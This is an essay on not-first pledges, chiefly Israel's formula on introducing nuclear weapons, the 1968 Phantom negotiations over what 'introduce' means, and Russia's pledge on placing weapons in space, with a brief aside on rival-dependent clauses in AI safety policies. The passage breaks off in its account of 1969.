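# Pledges not to be first: Israel's nuclear formula, Russia's space weapons initiative and AI restraint

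## What a pledge not to be first says, and how it differs from related promises

Israel has said since the 1960s that it will not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Russia has said since 2004 that it will not be the first to place weapons in outer space. Both are not-first pledges, promises not to take a specific action unless someone else has already done so. Some artificial intelligence companies have made similar promises, in which what they hold back depends on what their competitors have already released.

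The best-known text of the Israeli pledge comes from a speech that Prime Minister Levi Eshkol gave to Israel's parliament, the Knesset, on 18 May 1966. Ten days earlier, Egypt's president had told the press that he meant to begin developing nuclear arms. Eshkol replied that Israel had no atomic arms and "will not be the first to introduce them into our region" (Eshkol, 1966, *Statement to the Knesset by Prime Minister Eshkol*).

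Russia's version dates from October 2004, when its ambassador Leonid Skotnikov told the disarmament committee of the United Nations General Assembly that "we shall not be the first to place any weapons in outer space". In the same statement, reproduced in *PAROS discussions at the 2004 UN First Committee* (Johnson, 2004), he recalled a narrower Soviet promise of 1983 about anti-satellite weapons. Russia has since signed the pledge jointly with other governments. *Joint Statement By The Russian Federation and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2019) again uses "place" and covers "weapons of any kind". The English text of a 2015 statement with Venezuela uses "deploy", but the covering letter that sent it to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva uses "place" (Valero and Borodavkin, 2016, *Letter dated 23 March 2016*), so the difference probably comes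 from translation.

### Declarations, treaties and resolutions

Both pledges are declaratory policy, meaning what a government says it will or will not do, which can differ greatly from what it has or does. The *Israel Nuclear Overview* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes Israel as the only country in the Middle East that observers believe to have nuclear weapons. Israel neither confirms nor denies having them, a practice that scholars call nuclear opacity. Its pledge can coexist with an arsenal only because the word "introduce" is so loose. Some read it as possessing a weapon, others as testing or announcing one, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Crossing the Threshold*, Israel left the exact meaning vague.

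The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the nearest thing in binding law to Israel's pledge. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being and undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, whatever its neighbours do. Israel never signed the treaty, so its pledge takes the place of a treaty obligation.

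The United Nations General Assembly has adopted a resolution in favour of Russia's pledge every year since 2014, but these resolutions do not oblige any state to make the pledge or to keep it. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) said that General Assembly resolutions are not binding but may sometimes be evidence of customary law, the rules that arise when states act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Whether a resolution is such evidence depends on its content and on how the Assembly came to adopt it. The Court found that a series of resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal was insufficient, partly because several had drawn many negative votes and abstentions.

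The space resolutions are weaker still by that test. The latest, the UN General Assembly's *No first placement of weapons in outer space* (2025), only encourages states to consider a "political commitment", and EU member states announced in the *EU Explanation of Vote* (2025) that they would vote against it. Ambassador Skotnikov had acknowledged from the start that such declarations would not be legally binding, but argued that they would create a favourable political and psychological climate for negotiating a treaty, according to UN Geneva's summary, *Conference on Disarmament Hears Statements from Russian Federation, New Zealand, South Africa* (2005).

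A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at the time, so a model can lose that status as better ones appear. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, whether to chosen customers or to everyone. A company may have a model for months without releasing it, much as a state may, on some readings of "introduce", have a bomb without introducing it. A rival-dependent clause is a term in an AI company's safety policy whose force depends on what competitors have done.

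### No-first-use pledges, bans and moratoriums

People often confuse a not-first pledge with a no-first-use pledge, which is a promise by a state that has a weapon not to use it before an enemy does. The standard example is China, whose Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), commits the country to no first use "at any time and under any circumstances" and presents it as the only one of the five NPT nuclear powers to make such a commitment. The same report defends the modernisation of China's nuclear forces. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, discusses a Chinese restatement of the policy in November 2025 alongside an American intelligence claim that China had put intercontinental missiles into a third of the silos at its new bases. Neither the modernisation nor the filling of the silos,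 if the claim is right, breaks China's pledge, because a no-first-use pledge does not limit possession of the weapon.

Israel's promise applies at an earlier stage, to the weapon's arrival in the region. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, drew this contrast with China and India in *An Introduction to Non-introduction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). The difference matters for opacity, because a government that promises not to use its nuclear weapons first has more or less admitted to owning some. It also changes the trigger, the rival's act that ends the promised restraint. Under no-first-use, that act is a nuclear attack, and there will be little argument about whether it has happened. But the trigger for a not-first pledge may be a warhead in a storeroom or a device aboard a satellite, and governments may never agree on whether it is there.

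An unconditional ban applies whatever other states do. The 1967 treaty summarised in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* prohibits its parties from putting objects carrying nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon, with no exception for a state whose rival has already done so. Russia and China have proposed to extend this ban to weapons of every kind. Borodavkin and Wu (2014), in *Letter dated 10 June 2014*, submitted a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament. Its main undertaking is "Not to place any weapons in outer space", with no mention of who might be first.

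States can leave bans too. A party to the draft treaty could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and a rival's weapon in orbit would presumably qualify. But it would have to give six months' written notice and name the events, while a state that has made only a not-first pledge doesn't have to give notice or reasons. Skotnikov's description of the Russian pledge as unilateral and unconditional can mislead. The pledge is unconditional in the sense that Russia did not wait for anyone else to make the same promise, but it binds Russia only until another state places a weapon in space.

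A moratorium suspends an act for a period, or until some event such as the signing of a treaty. China has one on nuclear testing. In 2001 Russia proposed one for space, to last until states reached an international agreement. According to Johnson's notes of a Russian diplomat's speech, it would have covered the development of space weapons as well as their deployment. The 2004 pledge covers only placement, and its restraint ends if someone else puts a weapon in space first.

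### The six parts of a not-first pledge

A complete not-first pledge would specify six things: who promises, which act they will refrain from, in what area, which rivals count, what evidence shows that a rival has acted, and who judges that evidence. The Israeli and Russian pledges fully specify who promises, but they specify less and less as the list goes on.

| Part | Israel | Russia |
|---|---|---|
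| Who promises | The government of Israel | The Russian government, alone and jointly with others |
| Which act | To "introduce" nuclear weapons; no definition | To "place" weapons of any kind; no definition of "place" or "weapon" |
| In what area | "Our region"; no borders | Outer space; no lower limit |
| Which rivals count | Blank | Blank |
| What evidence shows that a rival has acted | Blank | Blank |
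| Who judges | Blank | Blank |

An undefined word can still be clear if states use it consistently. The International Court of Justice observed that the Hague Regulations on land warfare forbid "poison" without defining it, and that interpretations of the word differ. But it found it clear that, in practice, states take the word in its ordinary sense. No such practice has developed for either pledge. In 1968, American and Israeli officials disagreed over whether merely possessing a bomb amounted to introducing it. In 2025, the European Union said of a companion resolution on space weapons that almost any object in space could count as a weapon if someone used it aggressively.

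The area covered by Israel's pledge has changed from one version to the next. Arms Control Wonk gives "the region" for 1963, "the Arab-Israel area" for a memorandum with the United States in 1965, and "our region" for Eshkol's speech, while the usual form today is "the Middle East". An Iranian bomb would be inside the Middle East but arguably outside the Arab-Israel area. Russia's pledge covers outer space, which leaves out missiles on the ground that can destroy satellites. The United States gave this omission as a reason for voting against the Russian-led resolution in 2015, as Bodner (2015) reported in *The Moscow Times*. Israel, which has its own not-first pledge, also voted against the resolution.

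Both governments pledged only not to be "first", without naming the rivals they had in mind. Eshkol was clearly thinking of Egypt, but taken literally, his formula would also release Israel from its pledge if a great power brought warheads into the region aboard a ship. Read the same way, Russia's pledge would no longer bind it if either China or the United States put a weapon in orbit.

If a pledge sets no rules for evidence and judgement, the promisor decides these matters for itself. The draft treaty shows that Russia can fill such gaps when it wants to. Under Borodavkin and Wu's text, a device counts as placed if it circles the Earth at least once, follows part of an orbit before leaving it, or stays permanently in space. A weapon is any object in space, or component of one, produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other things. An executive organisation would hear complaints,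 could decide that a violation had occurred, and could send an unresolved dispute to the General Assembly or the Security Council, but the draft leaves verification to a later protocol. Evidence is a problem in space, and even a rival's admission that it has weapons there cannot establish who was first without dates. In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary said that the United States had weapons in space but, as *A New Arms Race is Threatening to Take-off* (Deen, 2026) noted, gave no date for their arrival.

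### The logic with two parties

Suppose two states have each promised not to place a weapon in orbit unless the other has already done so. If both keep their promises and each sees correctly what the other does, neither will ever place a weapon in orbit. The first state to do so would have to break its promise or wrongly believe that its rival had already placed one there. The same is true if both act at once, since neither would be acting after the other.

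A single mistake can lead both states to put weapons in orbit, each believing that it kept its promise. If B launches a repair satellite and A mistakes it for a weapon, A will conclude that its own pledge has lapsed. A may still hold back, because the lapse permits a response without requiring one. But if A does launch a weapon, B's pledge lapses too, and B may launch one as well.

This is close to the objection in the European Union's *EU Explanation of Vote* (2018). The member states argued that, without a definition of a space weapon, one state could wrongly conclude that another had placed a weapon, or could itself put up an object that another considers one. The second case requires no factual mistake, since A and B might agree on every detail of a satellite's orbit and equipment and still disagree about whether it is a weapon. "Sees correctly", in the argument above, therefore requires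 a shared definition as well as accurate observation. The European Union also said that the pledge could increase the risk of conflict, which the logic by itself does not support. States that had promised nothing could misread a satellite just as easily, although the pledge adds a ready-made justification for placing weapons in response.

Small chances of error also accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each state has a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has acted, that these errors are independent, and that any state reaching this conclusion launches. The probability that neither has launched after twenty years is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45 per cent. Each additional party with the same error rate would add 20 to the exponent.

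A state can lower this risk by requiring stronger evidence before it considers itself free of its pledge. But if B then places a weapon in secret and A fails to notice, A will keep a promise whose condition has already failed. How much evidence is enough depends on which of these errors a government fears more. A government that judges its own case can choose whatever standard it likes when the case arises, so outsiders would have trouble telling an honest mistake from a pretext.

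Finally, neither pledge includes a way to restore restraint once a state has been first. Even if A discovers that the satellite was harmless, or B takes its weapon down again, somebody has still been first, so a promise not to be first no longer forbids anything. Two states that wanted to restore restraint would need a different promise.

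## Israel's pledge, 1963 to 1968: the dispute over the word "introduce"

Israel had been repeating its pledge for more than five years before an American official pressed its ambassador on what "introduce" meant, and therefore on which act Israel had given up. The two men gave incompatible answers, but the arms sale they were negotiating went ahead anyway.

### Peres's answer to Kennedy

Israel secretly began building a nuclear reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958, and the United States took almost three years to identify the site. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then said the reactor was for peaceful purposes. When he repeated this to President Kennedy in 1961, he added "for the time being". Cohen (1998), in *Israel and the Evolution of U.S. Nonproliferation Policy*, considers Kennedy by far the most forceful American president on the subject. In March 1963 Kennedy said publicly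 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he told his officials to look for some kind of safeguards on Israel's programme.

On 2 April 1963 Kennedy asked Shimon Peres, Israel's deputy defence minister, about nuclear weapons at a White House meeting called on short notice. According to the American notes, which Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk, Peres replied that "we will not introduce nuclear weapons to the region" and added, "certainly we will not be the first".

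Peres had promised both that Israel would not introduce nuclear weapons and that it would not be the first to do so. The first promise would have bound Israel whatever its neighbours did. Later versions dropped it and kept only the weaker second promise. The change is easy to miss because some accounts of the meeting use the later wording. The Wisconsin Project's *Israeli Nuclear Program Pioneered by Shimon Peres*, for example, has Peres telling Kennedy only that Israel would not be the first.

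Peres recalled in 1991 that he had not wanted to lie to the President, "but I could not answer his question straight, either". Krepon thinks Peres improvised the answer, to the discomfort of other Israeli leaders. Peres also took credit for the formula, but Cohen reports in his essay for the Arms Control Association that Ben-Gurion had already used it orally in 1962. If so, Peres may have been repeating an existing formula, even if he decided on the spot to use it.

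Kennedy was not satisfied with the answer and wanted American scientists to visit Dimona regularly. In July 1963 he wrote to Levi Eshkol, who had just succeeded Ben-Gurion, threatening to withdraw the American commitment to Israel's security if Israel refused. In August Eshkol agreed to visits but left their frequency vague. For a few years the visits served as a weak check on Israel's promise. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that they were not rigorous enough to get the real story.

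### The memorandum of March 1965

The pledge became a written commitment under President Johnson, as part of a deal on tanks. The United States wanted to sell arms to Jordan to keep it from buying them from the Soviet Union, and was prepared to arm Israel too. *Israel's Nuclear Weapons* (Salt, 2010) describes Johnson's four conditions for Israel: support the sale to Jordan, keep the discussions secret, refrain from pre-emptive attacks on Arab works to divert water, and firmly repeat its intention "not to develop nuclear weapons". Johnson also wanted Israel to open all its nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, but wrote that he would not insist on this if he got the pledge.

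The signed pledge used the verb "introduce" instead of "develop". The Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Promises Arms Sale To Israel That Balances Sale to Jordan* reproduces the text from the State Department's records. In it Israel "reaffirmed" that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Arab-Israel area. In exchange, the United States promised Israel at least as many tanks as Jordan, of the same quality. It also promised to complete an unfinished German delivery of 150 tanks and to give Israel an opportunity to buy some combat aircraft.

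Accounts differ on the date of this memorandum. Krepon gives 10 March 1965, while a footnote in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 8 November 1968 gives 11 March. An American letter of November 1968, as transcribed in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israelis Request Phantoms, U.S. Wants Conditions*, gives 10 May. The May date must be a mistake, because the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* places the drafting on 9 and 10 March, and the signed text reached Washington at 8.38 p.m. on 10 March. It was already 11 March in Israel by then, which probably explains the one-day difference.

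Cohen maintains that non-introduction at the time meant, at minimum, no testing, possession or production. Any shared understanding of that minimum was unwritten, and his claim is slightly at odds with the vagueness of the word, which he says the United States did not press Israel to clarify.

American officials had some reason to ask for more. In January 1965 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats in Tel Aviv that he was nearly certain Israel had begun a weapons project, according to a record published in the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020). By early March Rodger Davies of the State Department had reported the embassy's conclusion that Israeli scientists were preparing everything for a device except its last-minute assembly. Salt, who quotes this report, gives the target date as 1968 or 1969. A country with that plan could have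 every part of a bomb and still deny, with some plausibility, that it had one.

### "Introduce" in public, 1965 and 1966

Both governments had promised to keep the memorandum secret, so Israel could not use it to reassure or warn Egypt, and Israeli ministers did so in speeches instead. Yigal Allon, the labour minister, told a dinner in Britain that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons, and added that it "will not permit any of her neighbors to start this destructive race". The best evidence for this addition to the formula is JTA's news report of the speech, *Israel's Minister of Labor Outlines Policy of Nuclear Development*.

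In a more famous version, Allon adds that Israel would not be the second either. Slovaronline's *Atomic Research and Development*, an entry on a dictionary website, dates this remark to 24 December 1965, but a secondary source can't establish his exact words. The difference matters because a promise to stop neighbours from starting a race suggests prevention. "Not the second either" makes little sense if taken literally, because a state that is neither first nor second must be third or stay out altogether. If Allon said it, he presumably meant that no rival would find Israel unprepared.

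In his statement to the Knesset on 18 May 1966, Eshkol included the pledge in a longer complaint about Egypt. According to JTA's report that day, he argued that Egypt had been the first to introduce every type of modern weapon and that Israel had been forced to follow. *Israel's Position on the Middle East Arms Race*, apparently a passage from the same speech, lists as examples supersonic jets, missile boats and heavy armour, all of which Egypt had received from the Soviet Union.

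In this usage, a country introduces a weapon by acquiring it. Egypt had introduced its jets when the Soviet Union delivered them, and Eshkol did not suggest that it also had to test or announce them. He also told the Knesset that nuclear weapons did not exist in the region. Cohen takes this denial as confirmation that non-introduction then included non-possession, and the passage on Egyptian arms, which Cohen does not cite, supports his reading. One could object that jets and boats are hard to hide, so Eshkol had no reason to distinguish possessing them from revealing them.

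In March 1966 the United States agreed to sell Israel its first American warplanes, 24 Skyhawk attack aircraft with an option on 24 more. According to Salt, the State Department tried to write limits on nuclear development into the contract but got only the usual formula. That same year, an Israeli ambassador repeated the pledge to Secretary of State Dean Rusk and said that Israel was not considering IAEA safeguards at the time. Rusk answered that if Israel went nuclear, "you will lose US support", according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

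### The devices of May 1967

By then Israel was close to having a weapon. Cohen writes that it could have carried out a full nuclear test in the second half of 1966, and the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War* estimates that in spring 1966 it was a year or so away. Eshkol ruled out a test, which Cohen says he knew would blatantly violate the pledge. He asked those who favoured one whether they thought the world would congratulate Israel. The government had not decided what the pledge allowed short of a test. Cohen lists several questions that were still open in 1966 and 1967, including whether Israel could produce weapons at Dimona without breaking its word and what it meant by non-introduction.

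In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into the Sinai peninsula, and aircraft, Egyptian in some accounts and unidentified in others, flew high over Dimona on 17 and 26 May. Israeli commanders had worried for two years that Egypt might bomb the site. In the days before the war, Cohen reports, Israeli teams assembled nearly all the components they had, including a handful of nuclear cores, into improvised but working explosive devices. Someone drew up preliminary plans to set one off over an unpopulated place as a demonstration. As far as Cohen can determine, nobody at the top had ordered the assembly. The project's leaders thought it inconceivable to do nothing while the country faced what they saw as a threat to its existence.

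The evidence for this is good but narrow. Israel has never confirmed it, and Cohen describes his material as bits and pieces. Other statements that seem to corroborate his account can be partly traced to him. Krepon writes that Israel is reliably reported to have readied a few weapons and the missiles to carry them, but he was summarising a history that he credits largely to Cohen. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) states that Israel had a device by 1967, but it accompanied an article that Cohen co-wrote. Salt leaves open whether Israel had finished weapons or only components ready for quick assembly. Peres also gave a hint in his memoirs. He wrote that in 1967 he put a proposal to the defence minister that "would have deterred the Arabs and prevented the war", and that state security still prevented him from writing openly about his part in those events.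 A nuclear demonstration would fit that description, but Peres did not say that he had proposed one.

If Cohen is right, Israel possessed nuclear devices from late May 1967, so whether it had kept its pledge depended on what "introduce" meant. It had broken the pledge by the minimum meaning that he attributes to the 1965 memorandum, but had kept it if the word required a test or an announcement.

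Few of the Americans who dealt with Israel knew any of this. In a March 1967 letter quoted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Rusk Concerned About Israel's Nuclear Capability*, the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, welcomed a cautious view of recent "alarming reports" and wrote that Dimona was not running at full capacity. In January 1968 the State Department was still "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" that Israel had not begun to make a weapon. According to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*, parts of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had believed otherwise since 1966 but did not tell the department. By the archive's account, the CIA told Johnson in summer 1968, while Salt thinks he knew by early that year.

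### What Warnke was to obtain

In 1968 Israel wanted to buy 50 F-4 Phantoms, which were much more capable than the Skyhawks. On 9 October Johnson announced that the two governments would negotiate. The NPT was already open for signature. Parker Hart, a senior State Department official, called the sale "our last best chance" to stop Israel from developing a bomb.

The negotiator who tried to use that chance was Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence. Krepon describes his instructions, from Rusk and Defence Secretary Clark Clifford, as being to add definition and constraints to Israel's pledge. Warnke, in *Memorandum on Conditions for Phantom Sale*, dated 29 October 1968, recommended making the sale conditional on four written assurances:

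- Israel would not test or deploy the strategic missiles it already had without the "advance knowledge or consent" of the United States.
- It would not make or acquire strategic missiles or nuclear weapons without the same knowledge or consent.
- It would permit inspections of specified sites twice a year and provide full information on any nuclear weapons programme.
- It would sign and ratify the NPT.

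He argued that a nuclear missile could deter Israel's Arab neighbours only if they knew about it, and would otherwise be of no value to Israel. Once they knew, Egypt and perhaps others would ask for Soviet nuclear missiles on their own soil. Israel might then strike first if it faced a massive Arab attack, and the United States would have to choose between a nuclear war and abandoning a country it had sponsored. He added that, once the Phantoms had made the United States virtually Israel's only major arms supplier, the world would generally hold Washington responsible for an Israeli bomb.

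In his memorandum Warnke also asked for the President's authority to attach any conditions to the sale, but Johnson refused. He had told Israel's foreign minister that signing the NPT would not be a formal condition, and Salt quotes him telling Rusk that he was "strongly opposed to twisting arms on the nuclear thing". The State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* records Rusk telling Clifford that the President "doesn't buy it at all". Clifford and Rusk argued strongly for conditions over lunch in early November, and Johnson replied that he had promised the aircraft without any. According to an account that Salt quotes, when the Israeli team arrived in Warnke's office the next day, it was obvious that somebody had told them.

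Historians give two compatible explanations for Johnson's refusal. Salt attributes it to domestic politics, above all to Johnson's belief that Israel's American supporters could help or harm him. Cohen suggested in an interview published by the History and Public Policy Program that the White House regarded the bomb as an accomplished fact and saw no point in pressing Israel, but never told Rusk and Warnke. Rusk clearly understood that Johnson would not link the two issues, so if Cohen is right, Rusk just didn't know why.

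### The talks of November 1968

Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador and a former chief of staff of its army, first met Hart on 30 October. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*, he asked whether the Skyhawk agreement should be the pattern for the new one. That would have suited Israel, which had only had to give its usual formula to get the Skyhawks. The Pentagon then took over, and on 4 November Warnke told Rabin that this sale was far more serious than the last and required clearer assurances.

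On 5 November Warnke handed Rabin a draft memorandum of agreement. Rabin read it and restated it as a list of conditions on missiles, nuclear weapons, the NPT and inspections, which Warnke preferred to call understandings. Rabin asked whether it was the official American position that Israel would get no Phantoms without them. Warnke replied only, "That would be my recommendation", according to the record in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Negotiations Over the Sale of Phantom Jets*. Rabin said he personally thought it would be a pity to put all this on paper "just for 50 Phantoms". Warnke answered that the sale was a much larger matter than 50 aircraft because it would make the United States one of Israel's principal arms suppliers. He later wrote to Clifford that Rabin's reaction had been "disturbed", according to a footnote to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that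 day.

Three days later Rabin read out his government's answer. He said the article on inspections was "completely unacceptable" and that Israel had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel", even for 50 Phantoms. Israel would promise not to use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, and it would repeat that it did not intend to be the first to introduce such weapons into the Middle East. Warnke replied that every international agreement limits sovereignty to some extent.

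Rabin and Warnke then argued over wording. Rabin objected to "inspect" because he regarded visitors to Dimona as guests, not inspectors. Warnke offered to write "visit" instead, and Rabin pointed out that Israel already permitted visits. Warnke replied that it permitted them only to Dimona, not to the places where it was making missiles. When Rabin asked what counted as a strategic missile, Warnke said one that could reach the Arab capitals, and Rabin accepted this at once.

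Warnke also pointed out that day that the standard sales contract let the United States cancel in "unusual and compelling circumstances", and he considered that an Israeli nuclear programme would be such a circumstance whatever the assurances said. He concluded that they were, to a considerable extent, arguing about mere words. Israel's representatives nevertheless appealed to the White House, and within days Clifford, at the White House's request, told Warnke to stop discussing the memorandum.

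With his draft gone, Warnke used the meeting of 12 November to find out what the existing pledge meant. Rabin had no instructions on this point and gave his own view, which was that a device counted as a nuclear weapon only if its owner had tested it, because no army could rely on a weapon it had never tried. Warnke objected that the United States had not tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it. (The device exploded in New Mexico three weeks earlier had a different design.) Rabin also suggested that Israel's pledge meant it would not test nuclear weapons or publicly declare that it had them. Warnke proposed that the pledge also rule out physical possession, and Rabin refused. Warnke then said that in Rabin's view "an unadvertised, untested nuclear device is not a nuclear weapon", and Rabin confirmed this.

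The exchange covers a device that its owner has neither tested nor advertised, but it leaves open whether a device that has been tested or advertised, but not both, counts as introduced. Later accounts differ on this point. In Krepon's version, Israel promises not to test and not to declare, which suggests that either act would break the pledge. Cohen and Burr (2006) write in *Israel crosses the threshold* that for Rabin, the weapons had to be tested and publicly declared to count as introduced, which suggests that Israel could do one without breaking the pledge.

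| State of the device | Warnke's definition | Rabin's, if either act is enough | Rabin's, if both acts are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled, untested, unannounced | Introduced | Not introduced | Not introduced |
| Tested in secret | Introduced | Introduced | Not introduced |
| Announced but untested | Introduced | Introduced | Not introduced |
| Tested and announced | Introduced | Introduced | Introduced |

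The devices that Cohen describes belong in the top row, the only one in which Warnke's answer differs from Rabin's on both readings.

Rabin's insistence on testing was self-serving, but he did not invent the idea that a country becomes a nuclear power when it tests a weapon. Every earlier nuclear state had announced itself with a test, and the NPT uses the same criterion to separate nuclear states from the rest. In a note from about 1969 or 1970, presumably by Allon, the writer says he keeps telling Kissinger that Israel is not a nuclear state, because the treaty defines one as a state that has exploded a bomb or device (History and Public Policy Program, *Undated, unsigned handwritten note, presumably from Minister Yigal Allon*). But the treaty's definition does not support Rabin's reading of "introduce", because the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons also covers untested ones.

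Warnke's definition also had a gap, because a state that keeps the parts of a bomb in separate rooms arguably does not possess a bomb. Davies had described this arrangement in 1965. In April 1969 Joseph Sisco, another State Department official, was still writing of a possible "last wire" approach, in which Israel would have everything it needed at hand but stop short of final assembly and testing. A rule against possession would also have to specify how much assembly counts, and would need some means of checking. The United States had asked for inspections and failed to get them.

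Warnke told Cohen years later that, on hearing Rabin's interpretation, he realised that Israel already had the bomb. This was a reasonable inference, since a government without the bomb would have little reason to argue over an untested device. But Warnke may have remembered more certainty than he felt at the time. In February 1969 he wrote to warn the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that Israel might already have nuclear weapons or be very close, and he still wanted a sustained effort to stop the programme.

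### Two letters and two definitions

At the fifth session, on 22 November, the Israelis raised more objections to the wording, and the two sides gave up on a joint text. They would exchange letters instead, so that neither had to endorse the other's terms. Rabin's letter, dated the same day, repeated the existing pledge and the promise not to use American aircraft as nuclear weapons carriers, but did not define "introduce".

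Warnke replied on 27 November that the United States would sell the 50 Phantoms and accepted Israel's assurances as Rabin had written them. He also recorded that he had made clear the American position that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" by a Middle Eastern power would constitute introduction. He did not mention the NPT.

Rabin telephoned Warnke, worried that Warnke's letter might imply that Israel accepted this interpretation. Warnke assured him that he understood it did not, and was ready to change the last sentence to avoid any misunderstanding. In the published text, that sentence concerns the American right to cancel if Israel acted inconsistently with "your policy and agreement as set forth in your letter". The test was therefore Israel's policy as stated in its own letter, which did not define "introduce". An American lawyer could have cited the preceding paragraph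 of Warnke's letter to argue that possession counted as introduction, while an Israeli lawyer could have cited the telephone call to argue that Israel had not accepted that definition.

The right to cancel in Rabin's letter also applied only before delivery, so each aircraft that reached Israel reduced what the United States could withhold. If Cohen's account of 1967 is correct, Israel was already in breach of the American definition when Warnke signed, and Warnke had good reason by then to suspect it.

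The letters were clearer than earlier versions about whose weapons counted. Rabin wrote that Israel would not be "the first power in the Middle East" to introduce nuclear weapons, and Warnke's definition referred to possession and control by a Middle Eastern power. Soviet warheads stationed in Egypt under Soviet control, the outcome Warnke most feared, would not have met that definition. Under this wording, Israel could hardly have claimed, as the 1965 text had allowed, that such a deployment released it from the pledge. Neither man seems to have raised the difference, which may have been an accident of drafting.

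### Was the ambiguity planned?

Peres used the word "introduce" in 1963 while answering an unexpected question under pressure, and colleagues disliked his reply. Eshkol's government had no agreed view of what the pledge allowed, even as Israel approached the nuclear threshold. According to Cohen, Allon and Yisrael Galili, another minister close to Eshkol, thought the pledge served a real Israeli interest, since they wanted Israel to stay ahead of the Arab states in research without being the first to bring nuclear weapons into the region. The record therefore doesn't support the view that Israel chose the word in 1963 so that it could exploit the ambiguity in 1968.

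On 10 September 1968 Allon, by then deputy prime minister, told Rusk that Israel had no nuclear weapons and repeated that it would not be the first to introduce them, apparently treating these as the same assurance. Two months later Rabin, the ambassador, told Warnke that they were different. Allon's statement is the fact hardest to reconcile with the idea of a plan, because a government carrying out a long-prepared policy would probably have had both men use the same definition.

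Peres improvised his words, but he admitted that he had chosen them to avoid a straight answer. By November 1966 Israel was telling American diplomats that keeping Egypt uncertain was the best way to prevent an Egyptian arms build-up, according to the summary in the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Report on Israeli Nuclear Policy*. This reasoning partly answers Warnke's later claim that a secret missile would be worthless. Neighbours who only suspect that a weapon exists may still be deterred, but have less reason to demand one of their own.

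Israel had found that its pledge meant less than the Americans supposed, and by the end of November 1968 it was deliberately keeping it that way. Rabin may have spoken without instructions on 12 November, but the whole Israeli delegation raised the objections ten days later, and the telephone call was made only to keep an American definition from becoming Israel's. The United States helped, first by failing to ask in 1965 what "introduce" meant and then by accepting a form of agreement designed so that the two sides did not have to agree on a definition.

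### What each side gained

The National Security Archive concludes that "Israel won" the talks. Israel got its 50 aircraft and secured the United States as the supplier of its main weapons, without signing the NPT or accepting inspections of its missile sites. Over three and a half years, the same promise had helped it obtain tanks, Skyhawks and Phantoms. Cohen describes the arrangement under Johnson as a bargain in which Israel gave the pledge in return for conventional arms. The pledge prevented little that Israel had wanted to do, since Eshkol had his own reasons for ruling out a test.

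The United States obtained none of the four assurances Warnke had sought. It did secure a promise about the use of its aircraft, a written statement of its own definition of "introduce", and a right to cancel that Johnson had shown no wish to use. In 1965 it had also obtained Israel's cooperation over arms for Jordan, which seems to have mattered more to the White House at the time than the nuclear clause.

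Yet by Warnke's own reasoning, Rabin's narrower promise was worth something. His October memorandum described a chain of events that began when Israel's neighbours learned it had a nuclear missile. If Israel neither tested nor announced a weapon, Egypt could more easily avoid asking for Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union could more easily avoid supplying them. The United States had wanted to keep the bomb out of the region, but had obtained only a reason to hope that it would stay hidden. Warnke's letter, with its incompatible definition, remained on file, and within a year President Nixon had reached a private understanding on the subject with Eshkol's successor, Golda Meir.

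## Israel's pledge since 1969: the understanding with Nixon and the later record

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, Israel had bought its Phantoms but not yet received them, so the United States could still cancel the sale. That year his officials again asked Israel to accept that "introduce" meant "possess". Rabin, still the ambassador, eventually offered another definition, but by then Nixon and Golda Meir had reached a private understanding that made the definition much less important.

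### The American study of 1969

In February 1969 Nixon decided that the United States would ratify the NPT, but he forbade any plan to press other countries to join. A former member of Henry Kissinger's staff told Cohen and Burr that Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb, and that the United States should not interfere.

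The Pentagon was more alarmed, and in April Kissinger ordered a secret study of Israel's programme. The result is in the declassified file that opens with Richardson (1969), *Israel's Nuclear Program*, a memorandum by Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson. The State and Defense Departments wanted Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to produce nuclear weapons. Defense officials wanted to threaten Israel's supply of conventional arms, and put the chance of avoiding a public confrontation at about 75 per cent. State Department officials feared the threat would drive Israel towards nuclear weapons faster, and preferred to start with persuasion.

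The departments also disagreed about how much Israel had to give up. The Pentagon's definition of "possess" included the explosive components of a weapon, so it would have covered a bomb kept in pieces, which Warnke's definition did not. The State Department would have deliberately kept that gap. It proposed a tacit understanding that Israel could sign the NPT and comply with it as long as it did not finish making a device.

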